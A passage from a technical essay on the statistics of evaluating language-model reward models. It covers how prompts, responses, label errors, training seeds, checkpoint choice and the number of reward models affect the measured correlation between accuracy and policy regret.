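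(c + k) × [V_prompt + 4V_response/k + 2V_pair/(k(k − 1))].

The simplest way to find the best k is to try whole numbers from 2 upwards. With the same invented values, the best k is 4 when a prompt costs as much as one response, 6 when it costs as much as five, and 7 when it costs as much as ten.

The advice is different for quantities that can be measured from a single response. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) finds that, when the total number of responses is fixed and the number of prompts is not limited, one response per prompt gives the smallest variance for such a quantity. Pairwise accuracy requires comparing two responses to the same prompt, so k must be at least 2.

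If a researcher wants to know the accuracy on a fixed collection of M prompts and tests a random subset of m, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* implies that V_prompt/m becomes V_prompt × (1/m − 1/M). The subtracted term, V_prompt/M, is the same for every k, so the best k does not change. Once the test set includes the whole collection, the prompt part of the error is zero and only extra responses can reduce the rest.

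The size of V_prompt depends on whether the aim is to measure one accuracy or to compare several. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in estimated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that spent the same calls on new questions first. Wang found that when two language models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more error to the measured gap between their scores than the choice of questions does. The two findings are compatible because a paired comparison removes the effect of question difficulty that both models share. For ranking reward models, V_prompt should therefore measure how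 much the gap in accuracy varies from prompt to prompt. If this variation is also small, it would help explain why extra responses did better than extra prompts in Wen and colleagues' tests of equal size.

Neither Messing nor Wang studied reward models, so a researcher would have to estimate the variance components from a pilot test. Four responses per prompt are enough for the pilot because they allow two comparisons that share no response.

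In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 100 prompts with 256 responses each. They needed a large pool for every prompt to measure the average quality of the responses that a reward model ranks highest. If the same design were used to measure accuracy, the standard error would be 2.0 points under the invented values above. Spreading the 25,600 responses over 6,400 prompts would reduce it to 0.4 points.

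### Paying for each comparison

So far, the extra comparisons have been free, as they are when a gold reward model scores the responses. If human annotators judge every pair instead, a prompt with k responses needs k(k − 1)/2 labels, and for a total of L labels

variance of accuracy = (1/L) × [k(k − 1)V_prompt/2 + 2(k − 1)V_response + V_pair].

No part of this expression falls as k rises, so two responses per prompt are best. Each label now gives one comparison whatever k is, and a comparison that shares its prompt and responses with others adds less information than one from a new prompt.

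Sorting five responses takes seven judgements instead of the ten needed to compare every pair, so the same number of labels covers more prompts. However, with 1,400 labels and the values from the table, 200 prompts with five sorted responses each give a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for 1,400 prompts with two responses each. Even if V_prompt were zero, five sorted responses would give a lower standard error than two only if V_pair were more than 12 times V_response.

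Wen and colleagues found a benefit for best-of-n sampling, but it shrank quickly with each added response when the label budget was small. Sampling error in accuracy could explain this benefit only if the gaps between their reward models varied very little from prompt to prompt or response to response.

### Errors in the labels

The calculations above assume that the labels are correct. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of what the reward model does. The reward model gets credit when it is right and the label is right, or when both are wrong, so

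measured accuracy = *a*(1 − e) + (1 − *a*)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(*a* − 0.5).

Label errors pull every accuracy towards 50% and multiply the gap between any two reward models by 1 − 2e. They do not change q, because when two reward models order a pair differently, exactly one of them agrees with the label, whether or not the label is correct. The number of prompts needed to tell the two models apart therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)².

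| Wrong labels | Measured accuracy of a 70% reward model | Measured accuracy of a 75% reward model | Prompts needed when q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 75% | 630 |
| 10% | 66% | 70% | 980 |
| 20% | 62% | 65% | 1,740 |
| 25% | 60% | 62.5% | 2,510 |

More prompts make the compressed gap easier to detect but do not restore its size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence from language-model benchmarks that the size of the gaps matters as much as the noise. They ranked small models trained on 25 datasets and checked whether larger models trained on the same datasets fell in the same order. The ratio of a benchmark's spread of scores to its noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of pairs in the same order, while neither the spread nor the noise predicted this well alone. They measured noise as the fluctuation in scores late in training,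 so the result supports the general principle but does not measure the effect of label errors.

Error rates in the upper half of the table are plausible. Zhou and colleagues labeled their benchmark with GPT-4 and compared its choices with human annotators' on a sample of 200 pairs. The two agreed on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. Sampling error could move these figures by six points or more. Some of the disagreement reflects mistakes or differences of taste among the annotators, so the share of wrong labels may be well below a quarter.

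Labeling errors tend to fall on pairs of responses that are close in quality. These errors lower measured accuracy less than evenly spread errors would, because a reward model already does little better than chance on close pairs. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a reward-model accuracy of 90% and no wrong labels, and half are close, with an accuracy of 55% and 40% wrong labels. The overall error rate is 20% and the true accuracy is 72.5%. Measured accuracy is 70.5%, whereas the same number of errors spread evenly would reduce it to 63.5%.

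Collecting several labels per pair is often an inefficient way to deal with wrong labels. If 20% of labels are wrong, a majority vote of three independent labels is wrong about 10% of the time. Detecting the 5-point gap would then take about 1,000 prompts and 3,000 labels, compared with 1,740 of each when every pair is labeled once. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive or when the score of each individual pair matters. To make individual scores more accurate, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes querying a judge more often on the pairs whose scores vary most. On two preference datasets, this reduced the largest error in any pair's score compared with an equal split of the same query budget.

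Running the same judge repeatedly cannot correct a consistent bias. If a judge and one of the reward models both favour long responses, the judge's mistakes raise that reward model's measured accuracy, and a larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark labelled by three AI judges, differences between the judges' overall standards accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 17%. Adding judges reduced the error more than adding items did.

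## How error in measured regret enters the correlation

The correlation relates two estimates for each reward model, its accuracy and its NDR. A larger test set makes the accuracy more precise, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the NDR that come from optimising and evaluating the policy.

| Source of error | What varies | What reduces or exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts | The prompts that the policy answers | More prompts |
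| Sampled responses | The responses that the policy happens to generate | More responses per prompt |
| Training seed | The policy that a PPO run produces | More runs per reward model |
| Checkpoint choice | The point in training that the researcher reports | A rule chosen before training |
| Hyperparameters | The learning rate, the KL penalty or n | Repeating the comparison with other settings |
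| Judge | The scores that stand in for true quality | More judgements for random error, a different judge for bias |

Best-of-n sampling involves no training, so it has no error from seeds or checkpoints.

### Estimating the result of best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to estimate the gold reward of best-of-n sampling on a prompt is to draw n responses and record the gold reward of the one with the highest proxy score. This uses n responses to produce a single noisy estimate. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a language model that answers questions using a web browser, gives a more efficient method. The researcher draws a pool of B ≥ n responses and averages the gold reward of the response with the highest proxy score over every subset of size n.

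Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from lowest to highest proxy score and let g(i) be the gold reward of the response in position i. That response wins a subset exactly when the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it, so

estimate = Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)] × g(i), for i from n to B,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a pool of four responses, sorted by proxy score, has gold rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. For best-of-2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate is 0.73. A single random pair would have given 0.5, 0.9 or 0.7. The estimator is unbiased, and the same pool serves for every n up to B. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses it in the form given here, with a proxy to rank the responses and a gold reward model to score them.

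If the pool contains exactly n responses, the formula gives all the weight to the top one. Wen and colleagues set n to 1,280, the number of candidates they had per prompt, so their main best-of-n results use only one selected response per prompt for each reward model. Averaging over 2,733 prompts still removes much of the noise. By their count, this required sampling and scoring 34,982,400 responses (2,733 × 1,280 × 10).

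A researcher could avoid most of the sampling by using one pool of about 3.5 million responses for ten reward models. This works because best-of-n candidates come from the initial policy, whichever reward model is used to rank them. The ten models would still have to produce 35 million scores in total. Sharing the pool also makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually good or bad set of candidates affects every reward model.

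Small evaluation sets leave much more error. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues used open-source reward models to select responses by best-of-32 sampling, and GPT-4o scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions. If scores on its ten-point scale vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2, each reward model's average score has a standard error of 0.22 points. Using the same questions for every reward model cancels some of this error. The rest could explain part of the fluctuation that Wen and colleagues observed among reward models of similar accuracy.

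When people supply the gold rewards, judging a whole pool is too expensive. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, propose an estimator that needs only one judged response per prompt. It predicts the reward of the best-of-n winner and corrects the prediction using the judged response. If the judged response has a higher proxy score than a share F of the policy's responses, the correction gets a weight of about n × Fⁿ⁻¹. In best-of-16 sampling, the weight is close to 16 for a response at the very top and 0.0005 for one in the middle.

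The estimate becomes noisier as n grows, because a few judged responses carry nearly all the weight. The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If prediction errors are equally variable at every rank, a correction based on 2,733 judged responses at n = 1,280 would be about as precise as one based on four responses at n = 1. The method suits moderate values of n, or cases where the predictions are already accurate.

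A noisy judge also overstates the quality of the selected response if the researcher uses the same scores to select and evaluate it, because selection favors responses that scored high by chance. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that an unbiased estimate from a fixed set of scores requires at least one more score per candidate than the selection uses. If 1,280 equally good candidates each had one score with a random error of standard deviation 1, the winner's score would overstate its quality by about 3.3. In the NDR, this would inflate J(gold) and make every proxy look worse. A gold reward model avoids the problem if it always gives the same response the same score and defines quality in the experiment.

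### Small denominators in the NDR

The gold gain is the denominator of the NDR, so when it is small, a modest error in it changes the ratio a great deal. The true NDR is 0.60 in both rows below.

| True gold gain | True proxy gain | NDR if J(gold) is 0.2 too low | NDR if J(gold) is 0.2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

In the lower row, an error of −0.5 would make the denominator negative and reverse the order of all the proxies.

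The effect of error in measured regret depends on how the researcher computes the correlation. All proxies compared with one gold model share the same J(gold) and J(initial). An error in J(initial) shifts and rescales all their NDRs together, and an error in J(gold) multiplies them all by the same factor. As long as measured J(gold) stays above measured J(initial), neither error changes a Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation among those proxies, so only errors in J(proxy) matter. If the researcher pools pairs from several gold models, a small difference between J(gold) and J(initial) for one of them can produce a group of extreme points. Correlating accuracy with the plain gain in gold reward, as Shang and colleagues did, avoids dividing by that difference, but gains measured by different gold models may have different scales.

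Wen and colleagues found more extreme NDRs under PPO than under best-of-n sampling. Small denominators would have this effect, but so would proxies that really do make PPO policies much worse.

### Variation between PPO runs

PPO adds an error that more evaluation prompts cannot remove, because runs that differ only in random seed can produce policies of different quality. The seed affects the order of the training prompts and the responses that the policy samples. PPO updates the policy on those responses, and the updated policy generates the next batch, so small early differences can grow. Testing the policy from one run on a million prompts would measure its quality very precisely but would not show how much quality varies between runs.

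For a reward model with s runs, and treating the denominator of the NDR as fixed,

variance of the measured NDR = σ²/s + V_eval.

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs that would remain with unlimited evaluation data, and V_eval is the variance from the evaluation prompts and sampled responses. If every run answers the same prompts, extra runs do little to reduce the part of V_eval that comes from the choice of prompts.

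Suppose σ is 0.10 and the NDR contribution of a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1, which comes entirely from the choice of prompts. These invented values give the following standard errors:

| Evaluation prompts | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 0.117 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| 2,733 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.037 |
| 27,330 | 0.100 | 0.058 | 0.032 |

With a single run, going from 2,733 prompts to 27,330 has almost no effect, whereas two more runs cut the error by 40%.

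Published intervals sometimes omit variation between training runs. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) compares PPO with supervised fine-tuning in 15 combinations of model and dataset, and calculates intervals from the rewards on individual prompts instead of from repeated seeds. These intervals show how precisely the evaluation measured each trained policy, but they are too narrow for a claim about how PPO would usually perform in that configuration.

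In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a robot policy to open a particular drawer, with either a learned reward model or the simulator's own record of success as the reward. They repeated the training several times with each reward and included both parts of the error by resampling the training runs and the evaluation seeds when they calculated intervals. With five runs per reward, policies trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer 9.2 ± 3.8 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's record. With eight runs, the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. This effect is large enough to distinguish from the variation between runs, but most differences between neighbouring reward models would not be.

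### How large the variation is

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about five percentage points. The number of runs needed to detect a true difference Δ between two training methods, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive, is

runs per method ≈ 7.85 × 2σ² / Δ².

At this level of variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Verma stresses that σ must be the spread between independent runs. Using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, would give a meaningless number of runs.

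The requirement falls quickly when runs agree more closely:

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point gain | 3-point gain | 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 points | 16 | 44 | 99 |

The smallest entries are too low, since the formula assumes σ is known and nobody can estimate it from one run. Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, the model with 4-bit weights varied about a third as much between seeds as the 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs required from 56 to about 7.

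Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, found much less variation. They trained models to solve programming problems with three rewards that differed in how strictly they tested the code, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the share of problems solved on the first attempt was at most about 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

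Even so, low variation between seeds does not guarantee that a study can rank the rewards. Two of the rewards gave the larger model success rates of 61.7% and 61.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The same runs differed clearly in the share of hard problems on which programs exceeded their time or memory limits, which was 17.3% under one reward and 8.7% under the other, with standard deviations of about one point. The correlation between accuracy and regret likewise depends on how σ compares with the true differences in regret. Independent errors in the NDR tend to pull the correlation towards zero, more strongly when the reward models lead to similar policies.

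Other experiments from 2026 lie between these cases or show that the variation itself varies:

- *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks. Its baseline method had a standard deviation of 1.0 point over three seeds, both on familiar types of task and on new ones.
- *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Runs from one starting model had a standard deviation of 0.19 points and runs from another had 1.08. With three runs each, a ratio this extreme would arise by chance about 6% of the time.
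- *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a modified version on competition mathematics. Standard GRPO had the higher first-attempt accuracy with two of the seeds and the modified version with the third. When the models had 256 attempts per problem, the modified version led with all three.
- *Why2Speak* (2026) trained policies with two different reward objectives and found that runs with the same objective differed more than the objectives did. Under one objective, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs.

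Scores can vary as much between seeds in supervised fine-tuning as in reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, using three runs that differed only in seed, and obtained scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or training method they measured. They calculated that, at 90% power, confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

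Three runs are also too few to estimate σ. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For Kirouane and Petrocheilos's estimate of 4.4 points, the interval is 2.3 to 28. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, saw this problem when they ran PPO and related algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated robot tasks. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval was 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and later runs gave different ones.

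Most of these figures come from training with rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer, and none is for the NDR of language models trained with PPO against preference reward models. They give a plausible range for planning, but a researcher still needs repeated runs in the intended setting, which can take a lot of compute. Each of Zheng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took about 600 GPU-hours, and each of the 32-billion-parameter runs on the same task took about 11,000. Ten reward models with three runs each would need about 18,000 GPU-hours at the smaller size or 340,000 at the larger.

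Verma's counts are for comparing two training methods. Detecting a correlation across many reward models does not require a significant difference between every pair, so a study can use fewer runs per reward model.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

Researchers usually save several checkpoints during a run. If they evaluate them all and report the highest score, that score is biased upwards, because the top-scoring checkpoint tends to have a favourable error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score among equally good checkpoints is too high by an average of 1.16 standard deviations for five checkpoints and 1.54 for ten. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints are usually correlated, which makes the bias smaller.

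Verma gives the example of a search agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on one set of questions and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions in each. With 500 questions in each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the margins that had guided the choice of checkpoint disappeared.

An equal bias for every reward model would leave the correlation unchanged, but selecting the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates the scores of noisier runs more. Suppose two reward models lead to policies with the same true NDR of 0.60 at each of five checkpoints. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 for one and 0.08 for the other, their expected highest measured NDRs are 0.62 and 0.69.

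Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold reward also changes what regret measures. Gold reward often rises and then falls during optimisation, so the chosen checkpoint may come from before the fall. The reported NDR would then exclude the damage from further training against the proxy, which a developer without access to gold reward could not have avoided.

A researcher can avoid this choice by using the final checkpoint of every run, or can choose the checkpoint with one set of data and evaluate it with another. *DyJR* (2026) evaluated checkpoints every 80 steps on the same six benchmarks that it reported. Selection made no difference in its repeated-run comparison because every run scored highest at the last checkpoint, but the paper warns that selecting checkpoints this way can cause optimistic bias in general.

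In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a small language model, with three training seeds per agent. The paper reports results for both the final checkpoint and the checkpoint with the best proxy score. For one agent, the checkpoint with the best proxy score did 1.4 to 3.2 points better than the final one in all five subject areas. In mathematics, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.7 points for the checkpoint with the best proxy score and 5.6 for the final one. For the other agent, both checkpoints gave identical results. The choice of checkpoint can therefore change both the average outcome and σ.

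### The judge and the training settings

A biased judge can make regret look smaller than it is, and using more prompts would not correct this. *WebGPT* used a validation reward model, trained on separate data, to predict how much people would like the answers selected by best-of-n sampling. The predictions were good up to n = 64, but according to the paper they should be too high for sufficiently large n, because strong selection will eventually favour answers that also exploit the validation model's errors.

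Measured regret also depends on how the policy generates its responses during evaluation. Verma describes a trained model that beat its base model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable next word, but did 23.6 points worse when both could reason at length before answering. A study that changed such settings between reward models would add their effects to the measured regret.

Training settings can change the correlation even when they are the same for every reward model. Wen and colleagues repeated their PPO experiment with the same reward models and several KL penalties. The table shows these results alongside those of the main experiment, which also had no KL penalty.

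| Agreement between accuracy and NDR | Main experiment, no penalty | Repeat, no penalty | Repeat, 0.01 | Repeat, 0.05 | Repeat, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.610 | 0.484 | 0.501 | 0.669 | 0.627 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.640 | 0.698 | 0.535 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.465 | 0.398 | 0.374 | 0.549 | 0.493 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.396 | 0.375 |

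Wen and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty strengthens the Spearman correlation but makes it less likely that the most accurate proxy leads to the best policy. They suggest that a small penalty keeps PPO more local and stable, but that a large one eventually dominates the reward. At a penalty of 0.5, training could collapse.

The two columns without a KL penalty differ in Spearman correlation by more than any gain from adding responses, and this gap is unexplained. Their Pearson correlations differ in the opposite direction. The Spearman gap also affects how much the KL penalty appears to help. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.05 increases the Spearman correlation by 0.185 relative to the repeat, but by only 0.059 relative to the main experiment.

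## The number of reward models and the uncertainty of the correlation

Each reward model is one point on the scatter plot of accuracy against NDR, so more prompts or training runs don't add points. With only nine or ten points, the correlation depends heavily on which reward models the study includes. The choice of reward models usually creates more uncertainty than the choice of prompts.

### Confidence intervals

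Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval for a correlation with the Fisher transformation. It converts the correlation r to arctanh(r), or ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose error is close to normal. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, give the general formula. The 95% interval runs between the two values of

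tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 × c / √(N − b)).

The constants b and c come from the statisticians Bonett and Wright and depend on the coefficient:

| Coefficient | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 3 | 1 |
| Spearman | 3 | √(1 + r²/2) |
| Kendall | 4 | √0.437 |

For a Spearman correlation of 0.75 across nine reward models, arctanh(0.75) is 0.973, c is 1.132, and the margin is 1.96 × 1.132/√6, or 0.906. The limits on the transformed scale are therefore 0.067 and 1.879, which convert back to a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.95 for the correlation. With an interval this wide, accuracy could be anything from an almost useless predictor of regret to an almost perfect one.

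| Reward models | Interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.50 | Interval for 0.75 | Study with this N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.29 to 0.88 | 0.07 to 0.95 | Frick and colleagues |
| 13 | −0.11 to 0.84 | 0.26 to 0.93 | Shang and colleagues |
| 17 | −0.01 to 0.80 | 0.36 to 0.92 | Malik and colleagues, PPO |
| 30 | 0.15 to 0.74 | 0.50 to 0.89 | |
| 50 | 0.24 to 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.86 | |
| 113 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.64 to 0.83 | Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 |

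An interval only 0.2 wide takes about 100 reward models at a correlation of 0.75, and about 245 at 0.50.

The formula does not include m, the number of prompts. A larger test set may change r, but when N is nine, the interval would be wide even if every reward model's accuracy were measured perfectly.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, redrawing the two responses to each prompt made the best-of-n correlation vary with a standard deviation of probably about 0.04. Drawing nine different reward models would make a Spearman correlation of 0.75 vary with a standard deviation of about 0.20, which is 25 times the variance. The comparison is rough because their figure combines results from ten gold models and excludes variation from the choice of prompts.

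The Fisher interval rests on the assumptions that the reward models are independent draws from a larger population and that accuracy and regret are roughly normally distributed. Real studies use whichever reward models are available or affordable, so the interval describes the uncertainty about the correlation among similar reward models.

### The recommendation of 250 observations

Psychologists often cite a much larger sample size for correlations. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, conclude that the sample should approach 250 in typical studies. Their criterion is stricter than requiring a single accurate estimate. They imagine a researcher who recalculates the correlation after each new observation, and they call the correlation stable once it comes within a chosen margin of the true value and stays there.

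In one data set, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 participants and 0.26 after all 274. From the 161st participant onward, it stayed within 0.10 of that final value.

To find a general figure, they simulated 100,000 such sequences of 20 to 1,000 observations for each of several true correlations. The table shows how many observations it took for a given share of the sequences to stabilize within a margin of 0.10.

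| True correlation | 80% of sequences | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 238 | 341 | 446 |
| 0.5 | 143 | 208 | 275 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 96 | 129 |

The figure of 250 comes from the top row because the average published effect in personality and social psychology is a correlation of about 0.21. Most reported correlations between accuracy and best-of-n results are much higher. If the true value is 0.7, about 65 reward models are enough by the same standard. A single study with 65 reward models would have an 88% chance of estimating a correlation within 0.10 of the true value, but the estimate would stay within that range as N grew in only 80% of sequences.

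The paper later needed a correction. It describes the margin as 0.10 in Fisher-transformed units, but a misplaced parenthesis in the code left the margin in ordinary correlation units, as nicebread explains in *corEvol*, the online repository for the corrected code. With the margin that the paper describes, the 80% figure is about 260 observations at every correlation. At a true correlation of 0.7, this margin allows values from 0.65 to 0.75 instead of 0.6 to 0.8, so it takes four times as many observations. The authors argue that ordinary units are the better choice anyway, and the published table remains valid for a margin of 0.10 in the correlation itself.

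A researcher who wants a different margin can use the software from Titz's *Introducing fastpos*, which runs the same simulation several hundred times faster. Titz also found that the original code leaves out sequences that never become stable, but this changes the 80% figure by only about one observation.

### Why 90 gold-proxy pairs are not 90 observations

The 90 gold-proxy pairs in Wen and colleagues' experiment come from only ten reward models. For their best-of-n correlation of 0.753, the Fisher formula gives an interval of 0.63 to 0.84 if N is 90, and 0.07 to 0.96 if N is 9, the number of proxies for each gold model. The real uncertainty is between these two, probably much closer to the wider interval.

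The formula assumes that errors are independent across observations, but the pairs' errors are not, because each reward model appears in 18 pairs and any peculiarity it has affects all of them.

A simple calculation shows how much information the pairs lose. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs with distinct accuracies, or 45 for ten reward models. Suppose the value for each pair is the sum of one contribution from each of its two reward models and a third part peculiar to the pair. If the two reward models' contributions account for a share p of the variance, the average over all pairs is as precise as an average over

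1 / [2p/N + 2(1 − p)/(N(N − 1))]

independent pairs. With ten reward models, this is nine pairs when p is one half and only five when p is 1. The same problem affects a correlation, which is itself an average of products of standardised values.

A researcher can allow for the dependence by resampling whole reward models:

1. Draw ten reward models at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
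2. Collect every gold-proxy pair among the models drawn, leaving out pairs that match a model with its own copy. Such a pair would have perfect accuracy and an NDR of 1 by definition.
3. Recalculate the correlation.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This is a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing from the data with replacement. It works poorly when N is very small. Ten draws from ten reward models include only 6.5 different ones on average, so each recalculated correlation usually relies on even fewer models than the original.

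A permutation test can check whether there is any correlation. The researcher puts the accuracies in one ten-by-ten table and the NDRs in another, with gold models as rows and proxies as columns, then shuffles the names of the reward models in one table so that each model's row and column move together. This breaks any link between accuracy and regret but keeps the dependence among pairs. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the observed one. Shuffling the 90 NDRs separately would also destroy the dependence and usually make the p-value too small.

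Results for different reward models can also be dependent when a study uses a single gold standard, because reward models with the same base model or training data tend to make similar mistakes. Seven of the 21 top performers listed by Malik and colleagues, for example, come from one developer, Skywork. A sample of 113 reward models may therefore provide much less information than 113 unrelated ones. Resampling whole families of reward models would account for this dependence if there were enough families.

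### Resampling prompts, reward models or both

Deutsch and colleagues faced a similar problem with automatic metrics for summaries. Researchers judge such a metric by scoring the output of several summarisation systems and correlating each system's average score with its human ratings. The data form a table of systems and input documents, much like the table of reward models and prompts.

| Summarisation study | Reward model study |
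|---|---|
| Summarisation system | Reward model |
| Input document | Prompt |
| Average metric score of a system | Accuracy |
| Average human rating of a system | Policy outcome |

They propose three bootstraps, which answer different questions. In terms of reward models, these are:

| Resampled | Held fixed | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Reward models | The same reward models tested on other prompts |
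| Reward models | Prompts | Other reward models tested on the same prompts |
| Both | Nothing | Other reward models tested on other prompts |

Resampling only the prompts is appropriate for a developer who cares only about these reward models. Anyone who wants to know whether accuracy predicts regret in general also has to resample the reward models. Under PPO, this also accounts for error from the training seed, which resampling prompts alone would miss, because each reward model is resampled together with its measured policy outcome.

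Deutsch and colleagues tested the methods on three collections of human ratings, with 58, 16 and 25 systems. They randomly split the systems and inputs into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each method. The table shows how often the interval contained the held-out correlation.

| Method | 58 systems, 48 inputs | 16 systems, 100 inputs | 25 systems, 100 inputs |
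|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| Fisher formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |

Deutsch and colleagues treat 95% coverage as ideal and conclude that resampling both is best. However, the held-out correlation is a noisy estimate from half of the data. If both halves have equal, normally distributed errors, a correct 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the other half's estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, the intervals from resampling both were somewhat too wide on two of the collections, where the Fisher formula did quite well. The intervals from resampling inputs alone were too narrow on all three.

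The second collection is the closest to a typical reward model study, since it has only 16 systems and half of that is eight. With all 16, resampling both gave an interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the Kendall correlation between human ratings and ROUGE-2, a metric that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary. With the first collection's 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

A follow-up study, *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022), measured how much a larger test set helps. Using the metrics to score each system on 11,490 inputs instead of 100 cut the variance of the scores by about 99%. The number of inputs with human ratings stayed at 100.

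| Resampled | Narrowing with 16 systems | Narrowing with 25 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 51% | 16% |
| Systems | 1% | 6% |
| Both | 14% | 12% |

The systems-only figures are low partly because that bootstrap never redraws the inputs, so its intervals don't include the error that more inputs would reduce. In the bottom row, which is the fairer test, using more than a hundred times as many inputs narrowed the intervals by about an eighth. According to the Fisher formula, raising the number of systems from 16 to about 21, or from 25 to about 31, would have narrowed them about as much. Some of the remaining width comes from noise in the human ratings, which corresponds to error in measured regret.

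Published confidence intervals can be narrower than the number of models seems to justify. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 language models by reinforcement learning. In one environment, it found a Spearman correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and how far it learned to exploit vulnerable users. The paper's bootstrap interval is −0.84 to −0.58, whereas the Fisher formula gives −0.97 to −0.39 for 11 models. The bootstrap interval is less than half as wide, so it probably leaves out much of the uncertainty from the choice of models.

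### The range of reward models

The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Accuracy can easily separate a very good reward model from a very bad one, so a study that includes both will find a high correlation. When the reward models are similar in quality, the same scatter in regret makes the correlation weaker, an effect called range restriction.

If regret depends linearly on accuracy with the same scatter throughout, the Pearson correlation in a new group of reward models is

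r_new = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where u is the standard deviation of accuracy in the new group divided by that in the original group. For an original correlation of 0.75:

| Spread of accuracy compared with the original group | Correlation |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.49 |
| The same | 0.75 |
| Double | 0.91 |

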